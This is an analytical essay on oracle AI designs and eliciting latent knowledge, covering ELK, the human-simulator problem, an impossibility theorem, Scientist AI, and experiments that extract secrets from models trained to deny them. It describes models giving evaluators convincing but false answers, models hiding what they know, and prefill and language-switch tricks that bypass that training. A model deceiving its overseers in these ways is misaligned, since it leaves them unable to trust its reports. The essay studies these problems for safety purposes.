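where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the preferred and rejected sequences. If v represents a concept, AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of that concept throughout. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

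Most of the vectors the team found were useless for teaching. To test each one, the team collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. A vector passed only if this student had not already learned the concept and learning it improved the student's play on the remaining positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Activations from human games accounted for 27.1% of the remaining vectors as well as activations from AlphaZero's games did, so the team removed those too, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

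Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred sequences for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each round, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's sequences and 47% afterwards. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

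Each stage had only four puzzles per concept, so one lucky answer could count as an improvement. The players might also have learned something more general, that the answers in this study tended to be moves a person wouldn't consider. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less prone to it. All the final puzzles came from concepts the player had just studied, so the scores can't distinguish learning those concepts from learning the general pattern. The result is promising but doesn't establish that the players learned these particular concepts.

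The method produces no written descriptions, and the players never saw a name for any concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. Any chess player can follow this explanation, but it covers only one puzzle. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice, and Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two may not be immediately clear. They describe the concept in terms of using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term strategic ends, but warn that this may not capture the whole concept. They also calculated which known concepts,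 such as control of space, were most closely related to it, but this doesn't define it.

A program chose the examples, and the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. This suggests that an expert may be able to learn a concept from examples even when it has no short definition. The weaker version of AlphaZero, which is not a general intelligence, also learned from examples, but it shared AlphaZero's internal format and never had to explain anything. Someone who learns to use a concept from examples may still be unable to say what it is.

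### Whether these translations needed general intelligence

Getting answers to narrow questions does not require general intelligence. Once people have labelled enough examples, a threshold on one feature or a formula with 11 weights can produce a yes or no. Premise 5 does not apply to such questions, because it covers only arbitrary ones. However, each new question needs its own labels. For Alzheimer's, that meant finding dozens of people with a diagnosis and a similar number without one.

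In all of these studies, a general-purpose language model or human experts did the translating when no label was available. This supports the translator claim better than any evidence from text predictors, because the broad competence clearly came from outside the predictor. But the researchers may have used a more general translator than they needed, and none of the studies compared Claude with a narrower system. Describing a protein feature to a biologist takes English and extensive knowledge of biology, but probably not knowledge of unrelated fields such as law, so a specialised translator might do just as well.

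A specialised translator would not be enough to answer open-ended questions. A patient who learns that their DNA fragments are unusually short may ask whether to tell their children or stop driving, and Pleiades contains nothing that would help answer this. Premise 5 therefore seems right about such questions when the predictor has no language, although a builder could meet the requirement by adding an existing text predictor, as in the picnic example. That whole predictor would then count as part of what is needed to extract answers.

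The builder would still have to connect the two models, and general intelligence may not be enough for that. Claude could describe ESM-2's features only because people had already written about the same proteins. If a predictor's data came from a source nobody had studied, even a very capable translator would have no descriptions to start from and would have to investigate the source.

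## Whether the translated answer reports what the model represents

People who build a translator can check only the answers they can judge for themselves. A translator can therefore pass every check by giving the answers its judges would believe, even if the predictor represents something different. In the example of the bull at the fair, a judge who shared the visitors' mistake would mark the predictor's answer of 950 kg correct.

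Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The aim is to get a model to report what it represents about things that people can't observe.

### A diamond in a vault

In the report's main example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera's video so far and a possible plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many plans, and the system carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal looks good, but so does a plan that lets a thief steal the diamond behind a screen that shows a picture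 of it.

To predict the video in the second case, the predictor has to represent the screen in some form. A builder could therefore add a translator that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The builder would train the translator on simple scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope it will also be right about scenes that would fool them.

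Two very different translators would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator looks up the diamond in the predictor's world model. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

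| Scene | Can people label it reliably? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it from behind the screen | No | "No" | "Yes" |

If every label is correct, the two translators differ only on scenes that the builder can't label, so they have the same loss in training. Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a lower loss. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get 20 wrong because of misleading camera angles. A perfect direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, while a perfect human simulator agrees with all 10,000.

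The measure of translator size used earlier, C(Q | P), has the same weakness, because it requires only that the translator's answers be acceptable. If "acceptable" just means convincing, a human simulator meets that requirement.

### Why more capability doesn't favour the direct translator

A better predictor represents more about the vault, but people still provide the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of improvements to the training and, for each one, look for a bad translator that would still do well.

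One improvement is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with it in a way that would fool other people, and then provide the correct label. A translator that simulates an ordinary viewer would now make errors, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would not. That second translator would still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but acquiring such knowledge by training a predictor may take far fewer resources than any process that also explains it to people. If so, a predictor given the same resources would still represent physics that the labellers don't understand.

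Another approach is to penalise complicated translators. The direct translator needs only definitions of "diamond" and "vault" in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the definitions can get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, for example from solid objects to atoms and then to fields, while the model of human reasoning stays the same length. Suppose that model takes a billion bits. The penalty then favours the direct translator if the definitions take 100 million bits for a modest predictor, but the human simulator if they take five billion for a much more capable one.

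Text predictors may make this problem worse. They contain a mapping from language to the world that a small translator can use, but they also contain a detailed model of what people believe and write. A prompt might therefore be enough to produce a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to reason about the video from scratch. This advantage could disappear if the predictor had ten trillion variables and the translator had to read many of them for each answer. They also consider penalising translators that can answer only after the video has been predicted, since the predictor should represent the theft before it computes what the camera shows. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently and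 only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can determine what people will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A translator penalised for answering late could learn to base its answer on what people will believe.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for new ideas. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of scenes with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so the strategy rewards translators whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. But sensitivity doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a translator could also vary them with an irrelevant detail of the predictor's state.

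These arguments show that making the predictor or the translator more capable doesn't make training select the direct translator over the human simulator. They don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator, because Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case and used simplified predictors that reason with Bayesian networks.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this conclusion in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added decision variables for the AI system's choices and utility variables for its training score. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the system observes that variable before it chooses.

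The main example is a weather reporter. The system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, along with a question, and chooses an answer D. The sunshine, Y, influences the measurements, but no instrument records it. The developers can compare an answer about the temperature with the recorded temperature, but they have no record to check an answer about the sunshine against, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the training score. The system might still infer the sunshine from the measurements better than the developers can.

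An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the value that the system's own world model makes most probable:

P_A(Y = D | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y | observations), for every possible value y,

where P_A is the probability in the system's world model. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide, in suitable environments, for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore rewards honesty wherever somebody can check them.

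Suppose an evaluator gives one point for each answer that matches the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts these guesses an evaluation simulator. The term covers both the human simulator and systems that predict an automated judge. They call a system robustly capable if it gets the best possible score in every set of circumstances under consideration.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, any training method that does not favour one robustly capable system over another may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

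The proof compares two scoring rules. One gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, and the other for the answer that matches the evaluator. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers earn full marks under both rules. A system that always matches the evaluator therefore gets full marks in training under either rule, and a method that may output any system with full marks may output this one. The system then gives the wrong answer when something fools the evaluator. For example, an engineer might label thousands of short programs as correct or faulty without error. A system trained on those labels could learn to detect faults, or to detect only the faults this engineer would notice, and the difference would appear only with a fault too subtle for the engineer.

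The proof is short because the indifference condition already contains most of the argument. Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem therefore shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest system, but not how often training would go wrong. The paper's title is stronger than this result, which is consistent with a method that produces an honest system 99 times in 100.

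The setting also leaves out much of the difficulty of translation. Every variable has a unique name that questions can use, and the system's world model contains the same variables as the real environment, so a question about sunshine automatically refers to the right variable. The theorem assumes that the matching that took so much work with protein and chess models is already done. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and ask what an honest answer would be if the question's variable corresponded to nothing in the system's world model. Christiano and colleagues considered this mismatch a crucial part of the problem, though they couldn't say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

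Leaving out the matching strengthens a negative result, because it shows that honesty isn't guaranteed even after somebody has matched every concept. A method that got around the theorem would still have to match the concepts. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects only the score, which isn't true of an oracle whose users act on its answers.

### What the theorem leaves open

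The theorem doesn't cover a training method that favors an honest system over an evaluation simulator with the same score. Penalties on complexity or computation would qualify if they reliably had this effect. Feedback based on the system's internal states might also work, and Friedl and colleagues suggest it for future research.

Access to internal states is not enough to ensure that a translator reports what the model represents. The translator in the diamond example already has this access, but its training rewards only its answers. Any reader of activations, including an Activation Oracle, can have the same problem if its training labels come from people who might be fooled. For the theorem not to apply, the training would have to depend on how the translator reached its answer, for example by rewarding it for using the predictor's representation of the diamond rather than its representation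 of the video.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* has the narrower aim of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from predictions in which someone tampers with the cameras. The approach is to look for something unusual in the mechanism behind a prediction, which would need very little translation. People could learn from it that a reassuring video had an unusual cause, but not what had happened to the diamond.

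### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which is designed to avoid the human simulator by changing what the predictor learns to predict. Before training, a program rewrites the data as statements that are all true. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs become statements of fact, such as "X is true". Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone wrote X, with the source and date. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the record that they wrote it is true even though the claim is false.

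Each statement names a variable that is either true or false. This includes statements that nobody has confirmed, so the latent variables have sentences as their names and people can ask about them in ordinary language. Given a statement y and a context x, the predictor Q estimates the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is the data set of n statements and P₀ is a broad prior, for example one that favours explanations with short descriptions. The same sentence can be both a latent variable and the content of somebody's claim. When the model has to explain why someone wrote X, the training always makes it assign a probability to X itself. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help, such as that the writer belongs to a group with a false belief. In the interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that the model wouldn't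 accept a flat Earth merely because many people asserted it, since a shared false belief fits the rest of the data better.

The probability that a statement is true can differ from the probability that someone will write it. Suppose a footbridge is equally likely to be open or closed. Each villager writes "the bridge is open" with probability 0.9 if it is open and, out of habit, with probability 0.6 if it is closed. After one such message, the probability that the bridge is open is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. The probability that the next villager will write the same thing is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78%. Ordinary text prediction rewards a model for giving the 78%. Scientist AI should have one variable for whether the bridge is open and another for whether a villager writes that it is, so that people can ask for the 60%.

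### A one-sided guarantee

Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* presents a guarantee that if the system is highly confident that a statement is true or false, we can trust its answer. The guarantee covers only confident answers, so the system might still have information that it doesn't report. This could be enough for a safety check, because people could refuse any action unless the system was confident that the action was safe. Whether an action will cause harm is usually uncertain, but the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is definitely true or false, so the guarantee can apply to statements of that form.

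The paper's version is more limited. For a chosen margin ρ, a failure is a question on which Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while the ideal posterior is below 1 − ρ, or Q is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the system fails when it gives more than 95% to a statement whose ideal posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% to one whose posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of failures among the questions people ask approaches zero as training computation increases. The proof depends on the paper's assumption that the share of questions with a gap of any fixed size between Q and the posterior approaches zero. The result follows directly, because every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2.

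An answer also counts as good if it matches the posterior, even if it is false. If all the available evidence supports a false conclusion, an ideal reasoner will be confidently wrong, and so will Scientist AI. Its confident claims are therefore true only to the extent that the data support the right conclusion.

The guarantee applies to proportions of questions, so the system can still be overconfident about a rare kind of question. If a search program uses the system to test plans, a long search can find the few plans that the system wrongly accepts, as with the false cures for Alzheimer's disease. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio acknowledges that a separately trained agent could exploit errors in this way. He proposes that the system also estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. That would help as long as the system recognised the questions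 it was likely to get wrong.

Bengio and colleagues also expect the variable named "compound C has property P" to acquire its ordinary meaning, because a single fact can explain laboratory results, papers and translations. A variable with another meaning would fit this evidence less well or need a longer description. They present this as a premise to test, and suggest checking whether the model's answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

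When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said the meanings of latent variables might drift. He had arguments that they shouldn't, but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. Such a test should detect drift in familiar cases. But an ordinary language model has learned what people would write, so if a theft would fool everyone, the test might not reveal whether "the diamond is in the vault" had come to mean "people would believe that the diamond is in the vault".

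### Whether the two claims conflict

The two papers' formal results are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without agency, such as Scientist AI, so they seem to rule out the other paper's guarantee that Scientist AI is honest. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers.

The impossibility theorem covers methods that reward agreement with an evaluator and give equal rewards to systems that agree equally well. Scientist AI's ideal training objective has a single minimum, which is the correct posterior for every question, including questions about latent variables. A predictor that simulated people whenever nobody could check its answers would have a higher loss, so the theorem doesn't cover the ideal objective. In the diamond example, a mistaken label also rewards the human simulator, while in Scientist AI a mistaken claim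 is only evidence about the person who made it. The exception would be if the program that prepares the data regularly labelled some kind of false claim as fact.

However, developers can't calculate the ideal loss for latent variables, because they don't know the correct posterior. They can train the predictor to fit the recorded statements and to keep its probabilities consistent. Suppose one version of the model takes the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" to be about the diamond's location, and another takes it to be about what careful observers would believe. If both versions explain all the records equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior, as with the rain and melted snow in the reservoir.

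Scientist AI has better data for separating the two meanings than the labelled videos in the diamond example. People write a great deal about mistaken beliefs, such as a museum's discovery that a painting it had displayed for decades was a forgery. A model that confused facts with beliefs would predict these accounts badly. Scientist AI also has separate sentences for beliefs, so it doesn't have to use factual sentences to represent them. This is a good reason to expect the right meaning in cases like those people eventually discovered. For deceptions that nobody could ever discover, the model has to extend that meaning beyond all its data. It may well do so, since a single consistent meaning is simpler, but neither paper proves that it will.

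The remark about Scientist AI is therefore reasonable for a practical version whose training can't separate the two meanings, but it doesn't refute the guarantee for the ideal version. Friedl and colleagues assume that words already refer to the right variables. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough varied data will make words do so, but they accept that ELK is "not fully resolved" because a network could also represent things it can't express in sentences.

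### Getting models to state what they withhold

Most experiments so far have tested an easier problem, in which a model has learned a fact that the researchers also know, but its training discourages it from stating it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created the secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues later used to test Activation Oracles. One had learned its user's gender from 500 example questions and answers that never stated it. The model gave advice suited to that gender but denied knowing it. To compare extraction methods, the team gave each method's output to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret.

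In the most successful methods, the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", or had it write the user's next message instead of its own. These methods didn't use internal states, and with them the smaller model identified the secret more than 90% of the time for the gender models and for a model following coded instructions. The training to deny the secret seems to have mainly affected how the assistant's replies begin.

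Almost every method failed on the Taboo models when the prompt asked for the secret word directly. The methods worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, because the training had suppressed only the English word. Adding random noise to the activations had little effect in any of the three settings, and neither did showing the models many examples of assistants that revealed their secrets.

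Methods that read internal states helped less, but they helped fairly consistently outside the Taboo setting. One, the logit lens, converts an activation from the middle of the network into the words the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped. Another used the features of a sparse autoencoder. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, in which case these methods have nothing to find in the activations. As a control, the team gave the smaller model the same kind of information from the original models. This didn't help, except slightly with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came from the secret-keeping models rather than the model doing the guessing.

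Planted secrets can also make a method look better than it is. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without ordinary conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and methods that read internal states did unrealistically well on Taboo. They corrected this by adding ordinary conversations to the training. However, each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning, and a model might represent a secret less clearly if the secret had emerged over long and varied training.

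*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran, 2026) studied models that their developers had already trained to withhold information. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the Falun Gong movement, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The most reliable ways to get more true answers were removing the chat format, including a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on general examples of honesty. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did, so it could recognise an answer as false after giving it. Linear probes trained on unrelated data could also detect falsehoods, with less computation.

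These results are good evidence that models can contain information that doesn't appear in their answers, and that simple methods often recover it. They don't show whether the recovered answers come from something like a direct translator. Many people have written accurately about the Tiananmen protests, so a model could also give the right answers by predicting what an informed person would write.

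*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to get answers better than the available evaluators could ensure. During training, the model learns to match evaluators of varying quality, with each evaluator's quality included in the input. People then ask the trained model for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. If the model represents the truth, answers that track it would be a natural extrapolation from increasingly good evaluators. However, nobody can provide examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model might instead extrapolate to an extremely thorough person who still misses what no person could detect.

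A test to distinguish the two translators would need a question that people get wrong, a model whose data determine the right answer, and researchers who know that answer some other way. Models with early cut-off dates might make this possible. Researchers could look for a mistake that nearly everyone made in 1930, even though published measurements already pointed to the right answer. They could then train a translator for a model such as talkie, using only labels that people in 1930 would have given, and see which answer the translator produced.

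## What this means for oracle designs

A translator that honestly reports what a predictor represents could still be dangerous if it had aims of its own. People who propose oracles hope to avoid this danger, because a system that only answers questions seems to need no aims. But it would need them if answering arbitrary questions takes agency as well as general intelligence.

### Whether answering questions takes goals

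In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that an oracle would need goals. You can tell someone the time only because you earlier bought a watch and learned to turn your head, and because you have a brain suited to such tasks, even though answering doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. An oracle would likewise have to plan what to learn, distil its data, improve its own code and pick one answer out of all possible responses. Hardly any of those responses would be useful, so something has to steer the system towards the few that are. Yudkowsky accepted that people might quibble about the word "goal", but insisted that this steering had to exist and be powerful.

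The choice between the words "steering" and "agency" matters because a process can steer toward a result without being an agent. The school method of multiplication always finds the product of two 300-digit primes, which is one number among roughly 10⁶⁰⁰. It uses no information about what will happen when somebody reads the result, so it has no agency. Planning what to learn and rewriting code do involve choosing actions for their effects, but the builder can do both jobs. In ordinary text prediction, people choose the data and a fixed procedure adjusts the weights.

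A reader on LessWrong gave a similar reply in 2011, using the example of a box that prints the exact probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns to the next bit of a sequence. The box wouldn't print patterns designed to give the operator a seizure, the reader argued, because a formula determines every number. Another participant objected that people might act on the box's predictions and feed the results back in as new data. The data would then depend partly on what the box had printed, and a practical approximation to the ideal predictor might end up searching for predictions that make themselves true. The first reader accepted the point. Pure prediction is therefore free of agency only while the outputs can't influence the data that the predictor learns from.

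The 2012 exchange over tool AI was about what a system does after it makes a prediction. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One objection, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that it had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver. An agent could calculate the best action in the same way, but would then carry it out instead of displaying it. Karnofsky also addressed the worry that a system would need to go out and gather data, arguing that a tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, print a suggestion that people collect it.

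Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in how the system displays its results. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. A system would choose this report only if it scored possible reports by what happens after people read them. Google Maps scores routes, not messages to drivers, so Karnofsky's separation holds as long as the display follows a fixed rule. Yudkowsky's objection applies when builders want better explanations than a fixed display can give and so let the system choose its words by their predicted effect on the user.

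A text predictor can write the explanation that a good teacher would probably write, without calculating what the reader will do next. Teachers choose words for their effects, so the predictor may reproduce their persuasion along with the explanation, but it doesn't need an aim of its own to do so. A general translator can therefore work without goals, although some will have them. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the usual picture of a superintelligence as a rational agent began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. That is one way to describe a very capable system, but a system can be generally competent without fitting it.

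One participant in the discussion of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, which looks back at the 2012 exchange, thought language models had shown both camps to be fairly wrong. Single systems had become more general than the tool camp expected, but much less agentic than its critics expected. Developers have since built agents on such models, including the ones that turned the Riemann proof into prose. This supports the distinction between generality and agency, but it also shows how easily people can add agency to a general system. Gwern argued that they would have strong reasons to, since a system that can only advise people will be less efficient and less intelligent than one that can act.

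Doing without goals also has a drawback. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its users do. If it doesn't consider consequences, the danger of an answer won't prompt it to add a warning. Asked which two cleaning products will clear a drain fastest, it may name a pair that gives off poisonous gas without mentioning the danger. A text predictor will often add the warning anyway, because careful writers do, but only in cases that resemble what those writers have written about.

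### A passive world model with a simple interface

Byrnes's 2019 proposal, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, keeps the intelligence in the world model and uses ordinary code for the interface. The model has no special entry for itself and doesn't represent questions as addressed to it. For example, the interface could query the model for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The answer might be a story about a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y, and people would then try the combination. Byrnes thought a system with no concept of itself as a physical thing couldn't plan to protect itself or manipulate anyone.

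The world model has to be general, including in its command of language, but the interface doesn't. This design is safer than letting an agent act, but slower, because users have to read each answer and act on it themselves. They also have to notice what a story leaves out. Byrnes gave the example of a scenario in which the cure turns out to be a plague that wipes out humanity, which the model had omitted as an irrelevant detail. The suggested remedy was to ask follow-up questions about lifespan, the environment and how the treatment works in cells. This makes users part of the translator, and it fails if they don't think of the right question.

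Commenters disputed the claim that the model would lack a concept of itself. They argued that knowing you affect the world helps you predict it, so training might well produce a self-model, and that nobody could tell in advance whether it would. Byrnes retracted the claim that Solomonoff induction was an obvious example of a self-unaware system. Within months, Byrnes had decided that a predictor could be a safe oracle even if it had some knowledge of itself.

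The reason for giving up the plan was different. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) explains that prediction alone no longer seemed likely to lead to general intelligence, and that reinforcement learning was probably also necessary. One argument for this view, from a 2025 comment evidently also by Byrnes, is that there are endless things to work out and even more possible inventions to consider, so only a system that wants something can decide which are worth thinking about. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts, for example, could study them forever, looking for theorems in the patterns or testing whether a sheep's diet affects its wool.

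This objection applies to the modelling and locating steps, but not to the simple interface. It is also weaker than it looks for a text predictor, because human writers have already decided what was worth studying, and a person who asks a question tells the system what to think about now. The objection is stronger for discoveries that need a long chain of choices about what to try next. The most capable reasoning models do use reinforcement learning, which partly supports Byrnes. By 2021, Byrnes had kept the predictive world model only as one part of an agent that plans and learns from rewards. Byrnes thought that proving this part safe would be an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole agent was safe.

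### Studying the model instead of asking it

Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, has no question-answering interface. Developers train a predictor and then permanently stop its learning. Researchers examine what it has learned, and may run it on examples to record its internal states. People then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The model isn't allowed to act, and nobody follows its advice.

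Two cases from the previous sections come close to microscope AI. Goodfire's researchers learned from a DNA model that the length of DNA fragments might help to detect Alzheimer's disease, and could then write a formula that worked without the model. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves tried to learn its concepts themselves. The predictor didn't have to be general in either case, because humans supplied the general intelligence needed to translate what it had learned. Microscope AI is therefore an exception to the conclusion that an oracle must contain a general intelligence.

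The model is safer because it gives no advice, so it can't manipulate the reader that way. Much of this safety gain disappears if researchers rely on another AI system to describe what they find, as Simon and Zou did with Claude, since they then have to trust that system's descriptions.

Relying on people to read the weights would make an oracle far less useful. If an expert took ten minutes to interpret each of the 16,384 features in the enzyme model's autoencoder, one set of features from one model would take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. People would also learn only what they could understand. And reading the weights would not provide answers that require a search, such as the factors of a large number.

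### A world model written in readable symbols

The world model would be much easier to read if it were more like a textbook than a neural network. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) sets out a plan to build such a model. It would consist of symbolic definitions arranged from the general to the particular, so that readers could find the part they needed. Ruthenis compares the effort of reading it to that of understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

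The plan relies on compression. Suppose 1,000 rain gauges each give a 10-bit reading during the same storm. Storing the readings separately takes 10,000 bits. If one 10-bit number describes the storm and each gauge needs only a 2-bit correction, the total is 2,010 bits. Introducing a variable for the storm therefore improves compression. Ruthenis expects a sufficiently powerful compressor, applied to enough data about the world, to find a whole hierarchy of such variables, with no piece of information stored twice.

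The variables could still be in a form that nobody understands. To prevent this, Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people can read, such as Python. If some alien set of concepts describes the world better, the compressor has to define those concepts in Python, and the definitions add to the total length. A neural network would be a long definition, because it would have to list every weight. A chain of short definitions, each simple once the reader knows the earlier ones, should be shorter overall, and the reader could follow it from familiar terms.

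The weak point is the assumption that short means readable, which did not hold for the versions of the Riemann proof. Very short programs often save space by using one expression for several purposes, which makes them hard to follow. Ruthenis expects some of this problem and hopes practical adjustments will fix it.

One commenter, a researcher in program induction (the automatic discovery of programs that explain data), thought the plan needed a revolution in that field or a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis replied that problems can become much easier when people approach them with tools from another field. Some do, but that isn't evidence that this one will. Ruthenis divides the task into three subproblems, two of which depend on each other. Learning a concept requires many examples of it, but recognising examples of the same thing in varied data requires already having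 the concept. The third subproblem, assembling suitable data sets, is supposed to break this circle, but Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for it.

Another commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis answered that something complex can still be readable. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in their head, but people can find what they need in it. This is a good reply for questions that can be answered by lookup, but it works less well for questions whose answers depend on thousands of entries at once.

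The same comment about wrinkled shirts was evidently aimed at this plan, and Ruthenis had two answers. Developers could choose data about a specific subject, and a person who understood the finished model could supply the agency by combining its concepts into inventions. Another objection was that an accurate model of the world has to include people and other agents, and a modelled agent that suspected it was being modelled might try to influence whoever reads the model. Ruthenis considers this one of the main ways the plan could fail. The proposed remedy is to leave agents out of the data, since a model of biology or physics might be enough to develop medical treatments. The commenter doubted that anyone could remove every trace of them.

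If the plan worked, people could inspect the whole model before they used it, which no other design here allows. The learning process would have to be extremely powerful, and the people reading the model would supply the general intelligence needed for translation. A model restricted to biology would be safer than a model of everything, but it couldn't tell a patient how to explain a diagnosis to their children. Success would also be risky, because a compressor good enough to build such a model would be a major advance in prediction, and somebody could use it to build a more capable agent. Ruthenis therefore doesn't plan to publish the details of the algorithms.

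### Naming the variables from the start

Bengio's Scientist AI needs hardly any separate translator to get answers out of the predictor, because its variables are named with sentences. But the predictor has to be general, because it must relate sentences on every subject to the evidence. It is meant to give the probability that a particular claim is true, whereas Byrnes's oracle returns a plausible story.

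The safety gain depends on the sentences keeping their ordinary meaning, and it has two drawbacks for users. First, the guarantee covers only confident answers, so a cautious user will have to reject many plans that would have been fine. Second, a probability doesn't explain anything by itself. If someone asks why a bridge collapsed, a component has to propose possible causes and select the ones worth mentioning before the system can estimate how probable each one is. Naming the variables helps more with the matching part of translation than with the explaining part.

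### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even with perfect translation, any of these systems can influence the outcome it predicts if people believe its answers. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 99.9% chance if they all try to withdraw their money, which they will do if a trusted oracle puts the risk of failure above 50%. Forecasts of 10% and 99.9% would both be accurate, but the expected log loss is about 0.47 bits for the 10% forecast and 0.01 bits for the 99.9% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. An oracle that chose the forecast with the lower expected loss would say 99.9%, and the resulting withdrawals would make the bank almost certain to fail.

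Giving people a forecast can also make it false. If a route planner shows ten thousand drivers that a side road is empty, enough of them may take it to fill it. Even a route planner, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, has to predict separately what will happen if one driver takes a road and what will happen if the program recommends it.

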